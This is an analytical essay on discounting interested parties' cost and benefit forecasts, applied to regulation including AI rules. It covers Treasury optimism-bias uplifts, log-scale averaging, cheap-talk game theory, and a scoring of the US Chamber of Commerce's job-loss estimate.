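Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, requires officials to raise their estimates of a proposal's cost and duration and lower their estimates of its benefits (*The Green Book*, 2026). Officials should base the size of each change on their own organisation's past errors. If they have no record of these, they can use the standard percentages, or uplifts, in the Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. For capital costs, the starting uplifts are 24% for an ordinary building, 66% for unusual civil engineering, and 200% for equipment and software development.

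Officials can reduce the uplift as they deal with particular risks. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), the 66% uplift raises the estimated cost of an unusual engineering project from £100 million to £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million and the basic cost rises to £110 million, for a total of £146 million.

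HM Treasury has no standard percentages for adjusting benefit forecasts because its consultants lacked the data. Instead, it tells officials to calculate the switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worthwhile, and to ask how likely that outcome is.

The Green Book also covers the assessments that officials write for new laws, and its advice could make those forecasts worse. It describes only upward corrections to cost, but reviews of American rules found that regulators overestimated total compliance costs more often than they underestimated them. The reference class should therefore determine the direction of a correction as well as its size.

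### Discounting an interested source

For a sponsored forecast, the reference class can be the sponsor's own earlier forecasts. A simple model of how such a forecast misses is:

log forecast = log truth + bias + noise

Bias here is the source's typical overstatement, and noise is the rest of its error. On this scale, forecasting twice the actual value is as large an error as forecasting half of it.

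Suppose a trade group forecasts that a rule will cost $1,000 million, and its past forecasts were typically twice the actual cost. Dividing by two corrects for this bias and gives $500 million. An independent economist, whose forecasts are unbiased and equally noisy, estimates $200 million. A reader can combine the two estimates by averaging their logarithms, weighting each in inverse proportion to the variance of its noise. Since the noise is equal, each gets half the weight, and the result is the square root of 500 × 200, or about $316 million.

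The answer changes with how noisy the group's forecasts are.

| Standard deviation of the group's noise, compared with the economist's | Weight on the group's corrected figure | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 80% | $416 million |
| Equal | 50% | $316 million |
| Double | 20% | $240 million |
| The group would publish $1,000 million whatever the truth | 0% | $200 million |

The group's bias is uncertain when its record is short. If the factor of two came from only five past forecasts, the group's weight would fall from 50% to about 45%, and the combined estimate would fall to $303 million. With a single past forecast, the combined estimate would be $271 million.

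The method also assumes that the two forecasts have errors with separate causes. The €31 billion and €2.4 billion forecasts for the EU's AI Act both used the same cost per system, so averaging them would not reduce any error in that cost. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a simulation in which combining a reference class with a separate model gave smaller errors than either alone, but real forecasters often use each other's inputs.

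### When a forecast carries no information

A record of overstating by a factor of two doesn't guarantee that dividing by two will help. Suppose the trade group had forecast $1,000 million for each of three earlier rules, which went on to cost $250 million, $500 million and $1,000 million. Its typical forecast was twice the outcome, exactly as before, but apparently it would have published $1,000 million for any rule. Its new forecast therefore says nothing about this rule, and the best estimate stays at the economist's $200 million. (The three outcomes could still serve as a reference class, but a reader would have those without the new forecast.)

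Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an interested party's advice can reveal. In their model, an informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for a misleading message, and the receiver can't check it. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

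For example, suppose a rule could cost anything from nothing to $1,000 million, with every amount equally likely. The trade group knows the cost and wants the regulator to believe it is $100 million higher. If the regulator believed exact figures, the group would add $100 million every time. The most it can credibly reveal is whether the cost is above or below $300 million, and the regulator will then assume the middle of that range, either $650 million or $150 million. If the true cost is exactly $300 million, the group would like the regulator to believe $400 million, which is equally far from both. If the cost is lower, the group prefers $150 million, and if it is higher, the group prefers $650 million, so it has no reason to lie about which side of $300 million the cost is on.

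If the group wants the regulator to overestimate the cost by $250 million or more, even that much communication fails, because the group would say "high" whatever the true cost. More generally, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) show that when exaggeration carries no penalty, an expert's claims on a single question can be informative only if the incentive to exaggerate isn't too large. A lobby that wants to stop a rule entirely probably has a very large incentive.

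For the same reason, a statement against a source's interest deserves more weight. Khan Academy's leaders had an incentive to praise their AI tutor, so their admission that it had been a non-event for most students is more convincing than the same statement from a competitor.

People seem to allow for bias, though not completely. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted a recommendation when they knew that the expert earned more by making it. But even experts known to be unbiased pandered by recommending whatever the decision maker already favoured. An independent consultant who wants to be hired again could pander to a minister in the same way.

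### Where the discount can go wrong

Simpson warned that it would be premature to relax cost-benefit tests on the assumption that regulators overestimate costs. Basing a discount on one sponsor's record avoids the blanket cut he warned against. If a source's forecasts are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, as the regulators' were in his sample, they should be given less weight rather than lowered.

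His point about lopsided costs is harder to answer. In his example of a rule that costs either 50 or 150, dividing the honest forecast of 100 by its typical ratio of 1.15 gives 87, which is below the true average. The discount estimates a typical outcome, but anyone adding up costs to compare them with benefits needs the average, which is higher. In the trade group example, if each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1 in logarithms (a typical miss by a factor of about 2.7), the median is $316 million but the average is $406 million.

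Sponsors may also know more than outsiders. A carmaker probably knows better than a regulator what a brake light costs, and the method allows for this by giving more weight to a less noisy source. The method can still fail if the reader is wrong about the source's bias. American companies' first forecast of the cost of auditing their internal controls was already less than half the actual cost. Halving it because companies usually exaggerate would have brought it to less than a quarter.

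*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to listen to experts who have a stake in the decision. It studies decisions with many possible actions and many unknowns, which describes AI policy fairly well, and finds an equilibrium in which the expert's advice is efficient. But the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority, so a regulator advised by industry would get good information and end up doing what the industry wants.

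AI may not fit any class of past projects. Designers of fusion power plants have the same problem because nobody has built one, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare the plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Planners also tend to believe their project is unique when it isn't. But critics of the method object that past projects provide evidence only about familiar risks, and AI that does its own research could bring unfamiliar ones.

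The adjustment to Google's forecast of £400 billion for Britain depends heavily on which class of past forecasts is used for comparison. IT projects in the British transport data delivered on average 21% less benefit than forecast, which would reduce Google's figure to about £320 billion. McKinsey estimated that organisations had captured between 10% and 60% of the value it once forecast for big data, which would reduce the figure to between £40 billion and £240 billion. Forecasters were far too pessimistic about solar power, which would suggest raising it. A reader should keep the whole range, because choosing a class whose answer seems right would defeat the purpose of adjusting the forecast. Smaller parts of a forecast are easier to match with a precedent. For example, audits of internal controls are a decent precedent for the hours that auditors will spend on an AI company's safety procedures.

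Safety advocates and agencies have interests too. OSHA overstated the deaths that all six of its safety standards would prevent, and a group that raises money to reduce a risk has reason to forecast that the risk is large. There seems to be no record of AI safety groups' predictions comparable to the record for regulators, so the size of their bias is unknown. It is therefore reasonable to give their forecasts less weight rather than treat them as neutral.

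Splitting the difference between two interested parties doesn't help either. If a trade group forecasts $1 billion and a campaign group $40 million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $200 million. If the trade group had said $4 billion, the midpoint would be $400 million, so this method rewards whoever exaggerates more. Halving a sponsor's figure has a similar problem, because a sponsor that expects it can double the figure first. Cantarelli and colleagues report the same worry about official uplifts, since a promoter can submit a low estimate knowing that the uplift will raise the budget later.

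Even a perfectly corrected average gives little information about rare, very large losses or gains. The average overruns in the British transport data leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end, because a few disasters would otherwise dominate the average. HM Treasury warns that ranges and 90th-percentile estimates also often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

Suppose an AI safety rule's only benefit is to make a $100 billion accident less likely. At a cost of $316 million, the rule is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than about 0.32 percentage points. That threshold would be 1 point with the trade group's original figure and 0.2 points with the economist's. Correcting the cost forecast therefore changes the threshold by a factor of five at most, while estimates of how much the rule reduces the risk could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Very large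 gains are also hard to estimate. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic benefits left out faster scientific research, which might produce the largest gains.

### What earns a forecast more weight

Some features of a forecast make its bias easier to correct or reduce its noise. The table applies them to the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate that extending Colorado's AI law nationwide would reduce employment by up to 713,000 jobs.

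| Feature | Why it helps | The Chamber's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed funder | Readers can guess the direction of the bias | Yes, the Chamber published it |
| Disclosed model | Others can change an assumption and see what happens | Partly. The assumed 1% rise in costs is public, but few readers could run the macroeconomic model behind the result |
| Dated outcome | Anyone can check it later | Yes, 2030 |
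| Range | Readers can see how uncertain the authors are | No, only an upper figure |
| Separate appraiser | Someone without a stake tests the assumptions | No |
| Planned later review | The authors expect to answer for their errors | No, and Colorado replaced the law before it took effect |

That is a score of two and a half out of six. A low score is a reason to give a forecast less weight rather than to divide it by a larger number.

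Publishing the model behind a forecast limits how much its sponsor can mislead readers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can lie without penalty, like Crawford and Sobel's, from models in which they can withhold information but can't lie. A sponsor that publishes its calculations is closer to the second situation, although it can still choose which results to publish.

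Development banks' forecasts are fairly accurate. The banks use separate appraisal and later review as safeguards, though nobody has shown that these caused the accuracy. For toll roads, PPIAF recommends that governments commission their own traffic study, have an independent body check it, and penalise or disqualify bidders whose forecasts far exceed the study's. A legislature could similarly publish its own estimate of an AI rule's cost before inviting estimates from others.

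Halving the forecast of 713,000 lost jobs would be arbitrary. The evidence that industry overstates costs by a factor of two comes from forecasts of compliance spending, and most of the forecast job losses come from knock-on effects. HM Treasury doesn't let officials count effects on GDP when they compare options, partly because credible estimates are rarely possible. A national AI law might be an exception, but the warning also applies to forecasts of job losses from the same kind of model.

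Changing the disclosed assumption is more useful. California's official hours imply a cost of about $40,000, which is 0.2% of costs for a business that spends $20 million. If the model responds roughly in proportion, replacing 1% with 0.2% reduces the forecast to about 143,000 jobs. That figure is still only as reliable as the model, but a company's invoices could show whether 0.2% is right.
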